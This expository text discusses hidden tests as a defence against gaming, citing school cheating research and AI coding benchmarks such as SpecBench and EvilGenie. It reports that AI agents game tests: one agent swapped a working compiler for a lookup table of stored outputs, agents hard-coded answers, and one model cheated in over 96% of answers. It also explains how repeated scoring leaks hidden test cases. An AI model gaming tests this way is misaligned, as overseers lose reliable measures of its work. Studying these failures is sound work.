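### When an announcement raises effort

Spreading the risk of being caught evenly is a mistake if people ignore small risks and respond only to large ones. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to show when an authority should announce where it will check.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a road is 100 miles long and has 20 police cars, each able to watch one mile. A driver gains 10 from speeding over a mile and pays a fine of 40 if a police car is there. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is 0.2 × 40 = 8 per mile, so the driver speeds the whole way. If they announce their positions, the driver slows down for those 20 miles. If the fine is 60 instead, the expected fine under secrecy is 12 per mile, so the driver stays slow for all 100 miles, but would speed on 80 of them if the police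 announced their positions.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. A student who finds learning hard may learn nothing if anything might be on the test, so the school should announce exactly what will be tested. More able students do better when the school is less specific, because they will study the whole syllabus if any of it might come up.

Whether the shop should announce which jobs it will check depends on how many it can check. With 100 at stake, a D of 0.4 and a saving of 20, a contractor takes care only if the chance of a check is above one half. If the shop can check only 30% of jobs and doesn't say which, care is worth 12 to the contractor, less than the saving, so every job gets the hard-coded repair. Naming that 30% in advance would get those jobs careful repairs. If the shop can check 60%, it should keep the selection secret, because care is then worth 24 on every job,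 while naming the jobs would leave the other 40% with hard-coded repairs.

The shop with the smaller budget can do better than naming the jobs it will check. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, random bursts of intense surveillance. The shop could likewise pick half of its jobs at random and tell the contractors that each has a 60% chance of a check. This uses the same number of checks, but gives contractors a reason to take care on half of the jobs instead of 30%.

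Announcing checks works less well for fragile work than the speeding example suggests. A driver who slows down for a watched mile is driving safely on that mile. But a contractor who hears that the shop will test the small supplier's file can add a second narrow repair by hard-coding that supplier's format too. The announcement then lowers D without making anyone more careful. The shop would be safer announcing which jobs face a high risk of a check than which cases the check will use.

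### A second exam two weeks later

Schools in North Carolina show how much of the effort put into an announced recheck has a lasting effect. From the 2008–09 school year to 2011–12, pupils who failed the state's end-of-year test in mathematics or English had to take a second test one to three weeks later. Only the better score counted towards the school's results. The pupils had little at stake, but under federal law a school that kept missing its targets could lose its entire staff or close.

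Schools gave a short, intensive course aimed at the retest to pupils who had failed, while those who had passed did other things, from previewing next year's work to watching films. In *Cramming*, Gilraine and Penney (2021) used this difference to measure the course's effect.

On the mathematics retest, scores rose by 0.236 standard deviations. Some of that rise was luck, because pupils who fail a test are more likely than others to have had a bad day, and would score higher next time without any teaching. Pupils who had passed took no retest, so there was no direct comparison. Gilraine and Penney used the known reliability of the tests to model the effect of luck, and checked the model against the fact that the lowest scorers improved most. Subtracting the estimated effect of luck left a gain of 0.140 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.083 in English. The mathematics gain would move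 an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 56th.

The study measured how much of the gain lasted using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Pupils who narrowly failed should be much like those who passed by a point or two, except that the pupils who failed had crammed. A year later, the crammers were ahead by 0.041 in mathematics and 0.032 in English, so about 30% of the mathematics gain and nearly 40% of the English gain had lasted. After three years, the advantage was about 0.014 in both subjects. Cramming had no effect on high-school graduation or on scores in the SAT, a university entrance exam.

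Aucejo, Romano and Taylor (2020), in *Does evaluation change teacher effort and performance?*, studied the same rule and found broadly similar later effects, with an advantage of 0.03 in mathematics after one year and 0.023 after two. They differ on how much of the gain had faded. They did not estimate the gain on the retest, but assumed that it faded by about half in a year, the usual rate for school programmes, which would put the original gain at up to 0.06. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on Gilraine and Penney's correction for luck. Their estimate is still the better guide to the retest, because they used the retest scores, and Aucejo and colleagues note that the effects of short-run teaching strategies could fade faster than usual.

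The two papers also differ in tone. Aucejo and colleagues describe the gains as real and lasting and, extrapolating from other research, suggest that the gains might be worth $1,500 to $3,000 per pupil in future earnings. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of effect on graduation or SAT scores, although some school programmes have raised adult earnings after their effect on test scores had largely disappeared.

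Their strongest evidence about the cause comes from about a third of school districts, which had already been retesting pupils in certain grades before the rule began, when the scores did not count towards the evaluation of teachers and schools. Those retests had no detectable effect a year later, but an effect of 0.034 appeared in the same grades and districts once the scores counted. While the rule was in force, schools with many failing pupils also held the first test earlier, which gave them more time before the second. They moved it back afterwards. The retest used new questions from the same bank, so fresh questions alone did not stop schools from preparing for it.

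Pupils who had just passed missed out on this extra teaching, although they would probably have benefited as much. An earlier version of the paper, *Does evaluation distort teacher effort and decisions?* (2019), presented this as its main finding. Similarly, if the shop announced that it would recheck only the repairs that failed on Friday, contractors would work on those and leave the hard-coded import unfixed because it had passed.

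## Writing hidden tests and keeping them hidden

A hidden test whose cases closely resemble the visible ones has the same weakness as the North Carolina retest, because people can prepare for it without seeing the questions. If the cases differ too much from the visible ones, even careful work may fail. Either mistake lowers D, the difference between the pass rates of durable and fragile work.

### Demanding nothing new

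A hidden test on a month-first file is fair because the first line of every file gives the date format. A test on a file without that line would be unfair, as would a time limit the shop had never mentioned.

Within those limits, a good way to make a hidden test informative is to combine conditions that the visible tests check separately. Suppose one visible test uses a file with month-first dates and another uses two files that a supplier sends on the same night. The hidden test can then use two files that one supplier sends on the same night in different date formats. An import that looks up the format once per supplier passes both visible tests but fails the hidden one, although the shop's instructions covered the case.

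*SpecBench* builds its hidden tests this way. One of its tasks is to write a database that supports SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, and a hidden test combines all three in one query. Every task also has a reference program that passes both suites, so a single program can satisfy all the tests. The specification may still not require everything the tests check, and the reference program can't rule this out because whoever wrote it may have known the tests. To look for requirements missing from its instructions, the shop could give them to a second programmer who has seen no tests, and reread them wherever that programmer's import fails.

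Unfair tests can also provoke the behaviour they are meant to catch. Gabor and colleagues found that nine of their 154 programming problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. For at least one problem, the tests accepted only an arbitrary one of several valid answers, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it from the test file. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems and Claude Code on three, although both rarely did so on problems with sound tests. The agents could read the faulty tests. If the tests had been hidden, honest solutions would have failed, and training that used the results as reward would have penalised them.

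### What SpecBench found

The 30 tasks in *SpecBench* range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The study ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. In each of about 2,000 runs, an outer search program had the agent revise its code repeatedly. Depending on the search method, the program either continued from the latest version or chose a version using the visible test scores.

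Nearly all the agents ended up with almost perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

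More searching did not reliably close the gap. In typical runs it stayed above zero throughout, and in the worst tenth it often grew as the search went on. For example, in one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new version looked up each program in the table and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program selected it for its higher visible score. A search program with access to the hidden scores would have kept the real compiler.

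Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

### Gaming or inability

Some results in *SpecBench* suggest that a model can have a gap between the two pass rates without gaming the tests, although the paper calls this difference the "reward hacking gap" and says that any positive gap reflects gaming. The paper also says that the SQL failure wasn't deliberate hacking. Weaker models, as ranked by MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), had larger gaps than stronger models, although their visible scores were nearly as high. A model that can write each part of a database but can't design the whole will produce this pattern without trying to cheat.

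One experiment helps separate the explanations. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the visible tests required it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. If a lack of incentive were the whole problem, adding the missing tests should have helped on almost every task.

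A small gap can also be misleading. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both suites and has a gap of zero, and some of the runs on the compiler task ended that way. A designer should look at the hidden pass rate and use the gap only to judge how far the visible score overstates it.

Another difficulty is that a gap between visible and hidden test scores may not be evidence of reward hacking. A compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote under human supervision passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of its failures were on invalid programs, which it compiled when it should have rejected them. *SpecBench* presents this as reward hacking under human guidance. But the compiler's developers had worked towards a separate suite of more than 900 programs, which did not test whether a compiler rejects invalid code, so an oversight is at least as good an explanation.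 About a fifth of the hidden compiler tests (61 of 299) check for such rejections. These tests are arguably fair, because the C language requires the rejections, but they go beyond combining the arithmetic, pointers and other features in the visible suite. An agent could combine all of those features correctly and still lose about 20 percentage points.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. In one experiment, they showed models up to three tests for each short programming problem and hid the rest. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked each solution for signs of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement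 expected by chance). The researchers measured hacking only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any test would appear perfectly honest.

A developer's options for fixing a failure depend on whether the model ever writes the careful repair. If it sometimes does, rewarding hidden-test passes can make it do so more often. If it never does, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. The developer then needs easier tasks or a better model, and stricter tests won't help.

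### Why EvilGenie's hidden tests caught so little

Hidden tests were much less useful in *EvilGenie*, a study by Gabor and colleagues that first appeared in November 2025. *EvilGenie* withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. The hidden-test results cover Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all three. A 2026 revision added models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but evaluated them with a model judge rather than hidden tests.

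On the sound problems, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, two had hard-coded answers, and three were heuristics (partial solutions that happen to work on many cases). Three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed both suites. The hidden tests therefore caught five improper solutions, missed three, and also flagged four honest attempts.

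A model judge did better. GPT-5 read each problem and the submitted code, and on the sound problems it wrongly flagged one solution and caught every improper one that the researchers knew of. The test included only 12 improper solutions, though. The researchers also reviewed mainly solutions that a judge or a test had already flagged, so they could have overlooked a trick that no judge or test detected.

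| | *SpecBench* | *EvilGenie* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | build a whole program | solve one contest problem |
| Hidden cases per task | 93 on average | at most 10 |
| How hidden cases differ from visible ones | they combine features | random draw from the same set |
| Main comparison | hidden pass rate against visible pass rate | hidden tests against model judges |

Much of the difference comes from how the two studies chose their hidden cases. A heuristic that gives wrong answers on 5% of all cases will pass ten random cases with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and it would take 59 random cases to bring that below 5%. A designer who knows where shortcuts tend to fail can find the fault with a single case. The shop's small supplier may send only one file in 20, so a random sample could easily miss its files, but a test written for month-first dates will catch the fault.

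Contest solutions are also short enough for a judge to read in full, while the programs in *SpecBench* can be tens of thousands of lines long. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on repairs to real software projects than on contest problems. *SpecBench* reports no comparison between its hidden tests and a model judge, so the two results do not conflict. Gabor and colleagues suggest running hidden tests first, as a cheap filter, and using a judge only where a solution looks suspicious. This works for finding blatant hard-coding, but it would have missed the three heuristics that passed all the tests.

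### Keeping the cases out of reach

Hidden tests need to be kept where the agent can't find them. In *EvilGenie*, the grading program wrote the hidden cases to a file only after the agent had finished. The visible test script printed the input and expected answer whenever a case failed. A hidden test that returned such messages to the agent would reveal its contents after one failure. Gabor and colleagues also mention agents that looked at later changes stored with the code to find solutions to SWE-bench problems, which come from the histories of real software projects. Published tests carry a similar risk. Half of the hidden tests for the *SpecBench* compiler task come from GCC's public test suite, which a model may have seen in training.

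Even well-guarded hidden cases become less useful with repeated grading, because each score reveals a little about them. Suppose the shop grades repairs on hidden files from its ten suppliers and tells the contractor how many the import handled correctly. Seven suppliers put the day first and three put the month first. A contractor who doesn't want to write code to read each file's first line can instead give the import a table with one format for each supplier. The contractor starts with the day first for all ten and scores 7, then switches one supplier to month-first and submits again. If the score rises to 8, the switch was right, and if it drops to 6, the contractor reverses it. Repeating this for each supplier brings the score to 10 out of 10 after at most 11 submissions. The import still never reads a first line, so it will fail when a supplier changes format or the shop takes on an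 eleventh supplier.

The same thing can happen to people who are not trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who checks each step against hidden data. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every record at random, so that nothing could predict the labels better than a coin toss. The analyst worked with half of the records and used the other half as the hidden set, kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both halves, and combined the strongest 500 into a predictor. The predictor scored more than 63% on both halves, although its true accuracy was 50%.

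### How fast the scores leak

If someone chooses k programs in advance and tests each of them on n hidden cases, the scores stay reliable even when k is large. By a standard result that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point, the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 hidden cases, one program's score will be within 2.1 percentage points of its true pass rate with 95% confidence. For 1,000 programs, all the scores will be within 3.6 points with the same confidence. This holds only if the programs do not depend on earlier scores, so it does not apply to a contractor who learns from each result.

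Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to exploit repeated scoring in a machine-learning competition where entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels and see a score after each attempt. The entrant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each guess kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The false improvement grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels, so four times as many submissions double it. With 4,000 labels, the method still works when the organiser rounds the scores with an error as large as 1.6 percentage points.

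The paper *The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions n test cases can support. If the questions are fixed in advance, the number grows exponentially with n. If each question depends on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to n, or to n² with Dwork and colleagues' method. For a suite of 93 tests, n is 93 and n² is about 8,600. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide, but a training run that repeats the same tasks many times could plausibly involve more than 93 questions.

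Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares a program's average score on the open cases with its score on the hidden ones. If the two are close, it returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out, so it can answer a very large number of queries only if few of them reveal a difference. Thresholdout is a poor match for hidden tests like those in *SpecBench*, which are deliberately harder than the visible ones and would use up the budget quickly.

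Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the margin is 2 percentage points, the score can improve at most about 50 times, however many attempts the entrant makes. This limits how many different sequences of programs the entrant could submit in response to the scores, so the formula for programs chosen in advance applies again, with a larger k. The error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, up to constant and smaller logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than the square root of log(k)/n. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later narrowed the gap between these two bounds with a version that uses random noise.

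In a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden labels, ordinary scoring soon showed large false improvements, while the Ladder's scores were off by only about as much as chance would explain. Real entrants may do much less damage. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition to predict the quality of photographs, and it produced almost the same ranking as ordinary scoring because the entrants had hardly overfitted. Those entrants were people who made a limited number of submissions, whereas an automated search that keeps whatever raises the score is closer to the simulated attack.

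### Reporting less and replacing cases

With so few cases, limiting what the shop reports only slows the contractor down. If the shop reported only whether all ten files passed, the contractor would no longer learn from each switch, but could still try all 176 tables with at most three month-first suppliers. If the shop instead used the Ladder and reported a new score only when it rose by two or more, switching one supplier at a time would reveal nothing, and the contractor could need up to 43 tries to find a pair of month-first suppliers.

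Coarse score reporting offers less protection when many entrants pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed to keep the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm, accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Many copies of an agent that share their scores would presumably have the same effect. Coarse reporting also reduces what an honest worker can learn from a failure, and a model in training can learn less from a single pass or fail for the whole suite than from a score for each test.

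Replacing the hidden cases with new ones removes the leaked information, but someone has to write or collect the new cases. Dwork and colleagues say that, before their work, using a fresh set each time was the only approach known to be safe. This may take the shop little effort, since its suppliers send new files every night. But the new files also have to be ones the contractor can't pass using what the old ones revealed. If the shop replaces each file with the next day's file from the same supplier, the contractor's table of formats will pass again.

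Dividing one fixed set into several and using each in turn gains little. If the shop splits 4,000 cases into four sets of 1,000 and scores a quarter of the submissions on each, the number of submissions k and the number of cases n both fall to a quarter. √(k/n) is unchanged, so the false improvement grows as large on each set as it would have on the full set. Scores on the smaller sets are also noisier. For a program that passes half the cases, the standard error doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. But a sudden drop in scores when the shop changes sets shows how much of the earlier improvement was false, and the shop can then give the old cases to contractors as visible tests.

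### Rewarding one set and measuring with another

Hidden tests create an incentive only if their results affect pay or reward. But once they determine a model's reward, each update fits the model a little more closely to those particular tests. A developer therefore needs some hidden tests to set the reward and others, kept out of the reward, to check whether higher reward still means better work.

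Khalifa and colleagues used a check kept out of the reward to detect cheating that the reward missed. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in the television game *Countdown*, and could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that tested the answer. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, then trained them with a reward for passing the test. A separate check, which had no effect on the reward, tested each answer against the original numbers and target. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would have appeared successful from its training reward alone, but it cheated in more than 96% of its answers in the final evaluation.

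They then tried subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each detected hack. This brought the hacking rate below 20%, and the model kept improving at the real task. Even with the largest penalty, though, a hack earned 0.25 and an honest failure earned nothing. Adding the check to the reward was fairly safe here because the check works for any set of numbers. Hidden tests for a database or an import are a limited list of examples, which a model may learn if they are used in the reward.

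In the competition that Blum and Hardt simulated, the organiser set aside another 8,000 labels and never reported scores on them. The combined guesses did no better than chance on those 8,000, however well they scored on the other 4,000. The shop could also keep a few suppliers' files out of all its paid tests, as long as contractors never learn how their work did on those files.

A reserve set also becomes less reliable if people act on its results. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that a benchmark may eventually become unreliable if a company uses it repeatedly to choose between versions of a system. A developer who checks the reserve, changes the training and checks again feeds information from the reserve into the model, even though no reward depends on the reserve.

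Dwork and colleagues show that if earlier results from the reserve set amount to b yes-or-no answers, they can raise the chance of a misleading result by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Suppose a fragile program has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a fresh reserve set by luck. After five earlier pass-or-fail results, that chance is at most 3.2%. After ten, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A score with 16 possible values reveals as much as four pass-or-fail results, so two such scores raise the limit to 25.6%. The shop would do best to decide in advance how many times it will use the reserve set, and to record only a pass or a fail each time.

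## Telling fragile work from bad luck and changed conditions

Suppose the import fails in week seven. The contractor may have hard-coded the date format. But the network may have dropped out for a minute, a supplier may have sent a file that no reasonable program could read, or one of the shop's own staff may have edited the import in week five. The shop can't tell from a failed check which of these happened, however well it guards its test cases.

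A failure is weaker evidence of fragile work when other causes of failure are common. Suppose 70 of every 100 repairs are careful and 30 are hard-coded, with pass rates of 90% and 50% as before. Then 7 careful repairs and 15 hard-coded ones fail, so about two-thirds of the failures come from fragile work. If accidents also ruin a quarter of all repairs, about 23 careful repairs and 19 hard-coded ones fail, so more than half of the failures come from careful work. A shop that refused to pay for failed repairs would then punish careful contractors more often than careless ones, and a trainer who based a model's reward on these failures would make the same mistake.

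### Why the best first scores tend to fall

Chance also affects the first score. Suppose the shop tests each of 100 repairs on 20 files chosen at random, and every repair handles exactly 80% of all files. The scores will still differ because some repairs happen to get easier files, and the ten highest scores will average about 94%. If the shop tests those ten repairs again on fresh files, they will average about 80%. Someone could easily mistake the 14-point drop for decay or cheating, although neither the code nor anything around it changed.

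Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When someone picks out the extreme scores on one test, the same people or programs tend to score closer to the average on the next, because part of each extreme score was luck. The drop is smaller if the repairs also differ in quality. Let m be the average score of all repairs, and let r be the correlation between scores on two such tests, which is 1 if only quality matters and 0 if only luck does. A repair that scored x on the first test will, on average, score about

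m + r × (x − m)

on the second. With an average of 80 and an r of 0.6, a repair that first scored 95 will score about 89. Low scores rise for the same reason, which is why Gilraine and Penney had to correct for luck in the North Carolina retests.

To find out whether a drop is larger than luck would produce, the shop has to retest some repairs that it has no reason to suspect and that scored just as well the first time.

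### The Chicago retests

Every spring, about 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. The results decided which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. Some teachers cheated by correcting their pupils' answer sheets or telling them the answers. The school district retested about 100 classrooms a year and had recently concentrated on those with the largest gains. Choosing classrooms this way catches cheats, but it also picks out the best teachers and the luckiest classes, and the lucky classes will probably score lower the second time even if nobody cheated.

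In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) describe helping the district choose 117 classrooms more carefully that spring. They looked for answer patterns that pupils rarely produce on their own, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. They suspected cheating in 76 classrooms, of which 51 had suspicious answers and large gains since the year before, 21 had suspicious answers but ordinary gains, and 4 had been reported in anonymous tips. The other 41 classrooms were for comparison. Of these, 17 had large gains without suspicious answers, and they picked the other 24 at random.

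Three to four weeks after the exam, specially trained district staff gave these classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table gives the results in points on the test's scale. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

| Classrooms | Number | Reading gain over the year | Change on reading retest | Mathematics gain over the year | Change on mathematics retest |
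|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | no retest | no retest |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random choice (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The random classrooms lost only 2.3 points, which shows how much the retest itself lowered ordinary scores. Pupils may have tried less hard because staff told them the result would not affect them, and the new version may have been slightly harder, but neither explanation can account for a loss of 16.2 points.

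Later score changes in the honest-looking classrooms with large gains show how much of a high score was luck. In mathematics, these classrooms and the suspected ones with large gains had almost equal initial gains, but the suspected classrooms then lost 7.4 points more. In reading, the suspected classrooms had initially gained 8.2 points more, so they would be expected to lose more through luck alone. However, Jacob and Levitt estimated that each extra point of initial gain went with an extra loss of only 0.2 points or slightly more, which explains about 2 points of the nearly 17-point difference in losses.

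Regression to the mean is an even worse explanation for the drop in scores in the 21 classrooms with suspicious answers and ordinary gains. Their first scores had risen by little more than the district average, so luck would have produced hardly any drop. On the retest, they lost 8.8 points in reading and 10.5 in mathematics, which left a reading gain of only 7.8 points for the year. Jacob and Levitt suggest that these teachers had taught their pupils very little and cheated to hide it.

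The retest also gave some evidence that some of the suspected classrooms had made real gains. In mathematics, classrooms with suspicious answers and large gains kept 19.3 points of their gain, more than the district average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt think this was because they chose classrooms partly for their large gains, and so included some honest ones whose pupils had learned a lot.

None of the 17 honest-looking classrooms with large gains lost more than 7 points in reading, but more than 80% of the suspected classrooms with large gains did, as did nearly 60% of those with ordinary gains. Still, 17 classrooms are too few to establish 7 points as the most that scores can drop without cheating. The district didn't treat the retest as proof, so it investigated the 29 classrooms whose scores had fallen furthest, by more than a year's progress on average, checking the answer sheets for erasures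 and visiting the schools. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam. This time, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the district disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some.

A retest like this can expose false scores, but it can't show that the teaching was broad or that the learning lasted. Pupils who had drilled only for the Iowa test would do well on both versions, and a few weeks is too short for them to forget much. For the shop, a fixed date format in the code would be the equivalent of a suspicious pattern of answers. The comparison group would be repairs that passed Friday's tests equally well but do read the first line of each file.

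### When an agent builds on an agent's code

For AI-written code, changed surroundings and other people's edits are harder to rule out, because projects change constantly. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed both by running the later work themselves. Their framework, CodeThread, uses public benchmarks in which each task is a change to a real program, with tests to grade it. The researchers delete the contents of the functions that the change will affect and have an agent write them again. They keep the agent's version only if it passes all the existing tests and still fails the tests for the coming change. The same model then attempts the change separately on the developers' code and the agent's, and the same tests grade both attempts.

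Patel and colleagues tested four models, since superseded, on four benchmarks. The success rate was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks often require long changes across several files. GPT-5's rate dropped 12.5 points on another benchmark, but that was a difference of two tasks out of 16.

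Each model attempted each task only once on each version of the code, and agents don't always get the same result twice. In 454 cases, the two attempts had different outcomes. The agent succeeded only on human code in 64.3% of these (about 292) and only on agent code in the other 35.7% (about 162). If it made no difference who had written the code, the split should have been roughly even, so the overall effect is probably real. But if the 162 cases were all luck, then luck probably produced about as many in the other direction, which would be more than half of the 292. One failure on agent code and one success on human code are therefore only weak evidence that the inherited code caused the failure. Several attempts on each version would provide much stronger evidence.

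The clearest predictors of which attempts would fail only on the agent's code were differences in how the agent's version checked its input and handled errors. Standard measures of code quality, such as complexity and length, mostly did not predict these failures. Since both versions passed the existing tests, the tests probably didn't cover the behaviour that differed, which would mean that some of the agent's code handled a narrower range of cases from the start.

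Pan and colleagues studied three-task sequences and found no such drop when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. The size of the changes may explain part of the disagreement. The changes in Pan's study were mostly small, and in CodeThread the average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes but 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Public benchmarks may also matter, because the human version would be easier for a model that had seen the developers' code and its later fix during training.

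Evaluators can also look for hidden weaknesses by inspecting the structure of the code on the day it is due. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small programming tasks with two kinds of hidden check, one for whether the program works and one for whether its structure will make later changes easy. They tried 23 combinations of model and tool. In 64 of the 483 results, the code passed every functional test but failed the structural check.

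In one of their tasks, the agent writes a function that adds two numbers, then extends it in steps to more types of number. In 17 of the 23 combinations, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each type instead of one general version. This fails the structural check because every new type will need another copy. But a developer who expects to need only four types might reasonably prefer four short functions. The changes that would cause trouble may never be made, so the shop would need to know that trouble did follow before it withheld pay over a failed check.

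### How long AI-written code lasts

In real projects, the most convenient measure of code is how often people change it. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) took 508 files that agents had created and 508 that people had created in the same 100 projects over the same period, and followed each file for at least six months. In the first month, developers changed the agents' files about half as often as the human ones, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 1,543 changes, 9% fewer than the 1,695 made to the human files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the changes to the agents' files and 16.8% of the changes to the human ones.

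Sawada and colleagues warn that good code is not the only possible explanation for these figures. Developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and some of the files may hardly be used. The hard-coded import may go unchanged for a year while it records the small supplier's dates wrongly, and a careful import may need an edit every time the shop wants a new feature. The hard-coded import would then look better if the shop only counted changes. The shop would learn more from the number of wrong dates per thousand deliveries, which takes account of how much each import is used.

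Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* how much a comparison of agent and human code depends on the measure, even for the same code. They followed about 644,000 lines from 2,794 contributions to 215 projects for at least five months and recorded when someone first changed or deleted each line. They compared agent code with human code using a hazard ratio. If 1 in 1,000 untouched human lines changes on a given day and 1.5 in 1,000 untouched agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer.

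The table gives their results for Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks.

| How the researchers counted Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each contribution counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of neighbouring lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line counts once, without Devin's largest contribution | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
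| Each line counts once, only contributions with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

A single contribution of 36,537 lines causes much of this variation. It contains 42% of Devin's lines, and people changed fewer than 5% of those. It makes Devin's code look long-lasting when each line counts equally, but has almost no influence when the count is by contribution. The eight-month rule raises the ratio mainly because it excludes this contribution and 141 others that were too recent. The ratio hardly changed when the researchers left out the same contributions but stopped following the rest after five months.

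The number of changes recorded also depends on how a method tracks each line. Some methods look for the line at its old position in the file, so they record a change whenever someone adds a line above it. When Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the changes recorded by such a method were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line when it moves. Files generated by a program also inflate the count, because each new version replaces thousands of lines at once. The share of human lines that appeared to change was 46.5% with these files and copied third-party code included, and 25% without them.

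The results for Devin depended most on how Rahman and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. One edit can change thousands of lines in a project, so those lines shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code from all the projects in 22 ways. When they treated every line or block as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons showed that people changed Devin's code significantly sooner. When they allowed for the grouping of code within projects, only three did, and they got similar numbers after shuffling the labels for who had written the code.

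Comparing Devin's code only with human code in the same project removes the effect of differences between projects, and none of the 22 comparisons of this kind found a significant difference. But only 31 projects contained both, so the researchers could have missed a large difference. They could have reliably detected one only if people had changed Devin's code at less than a third of the rate for human code, or at more than three times that rate.

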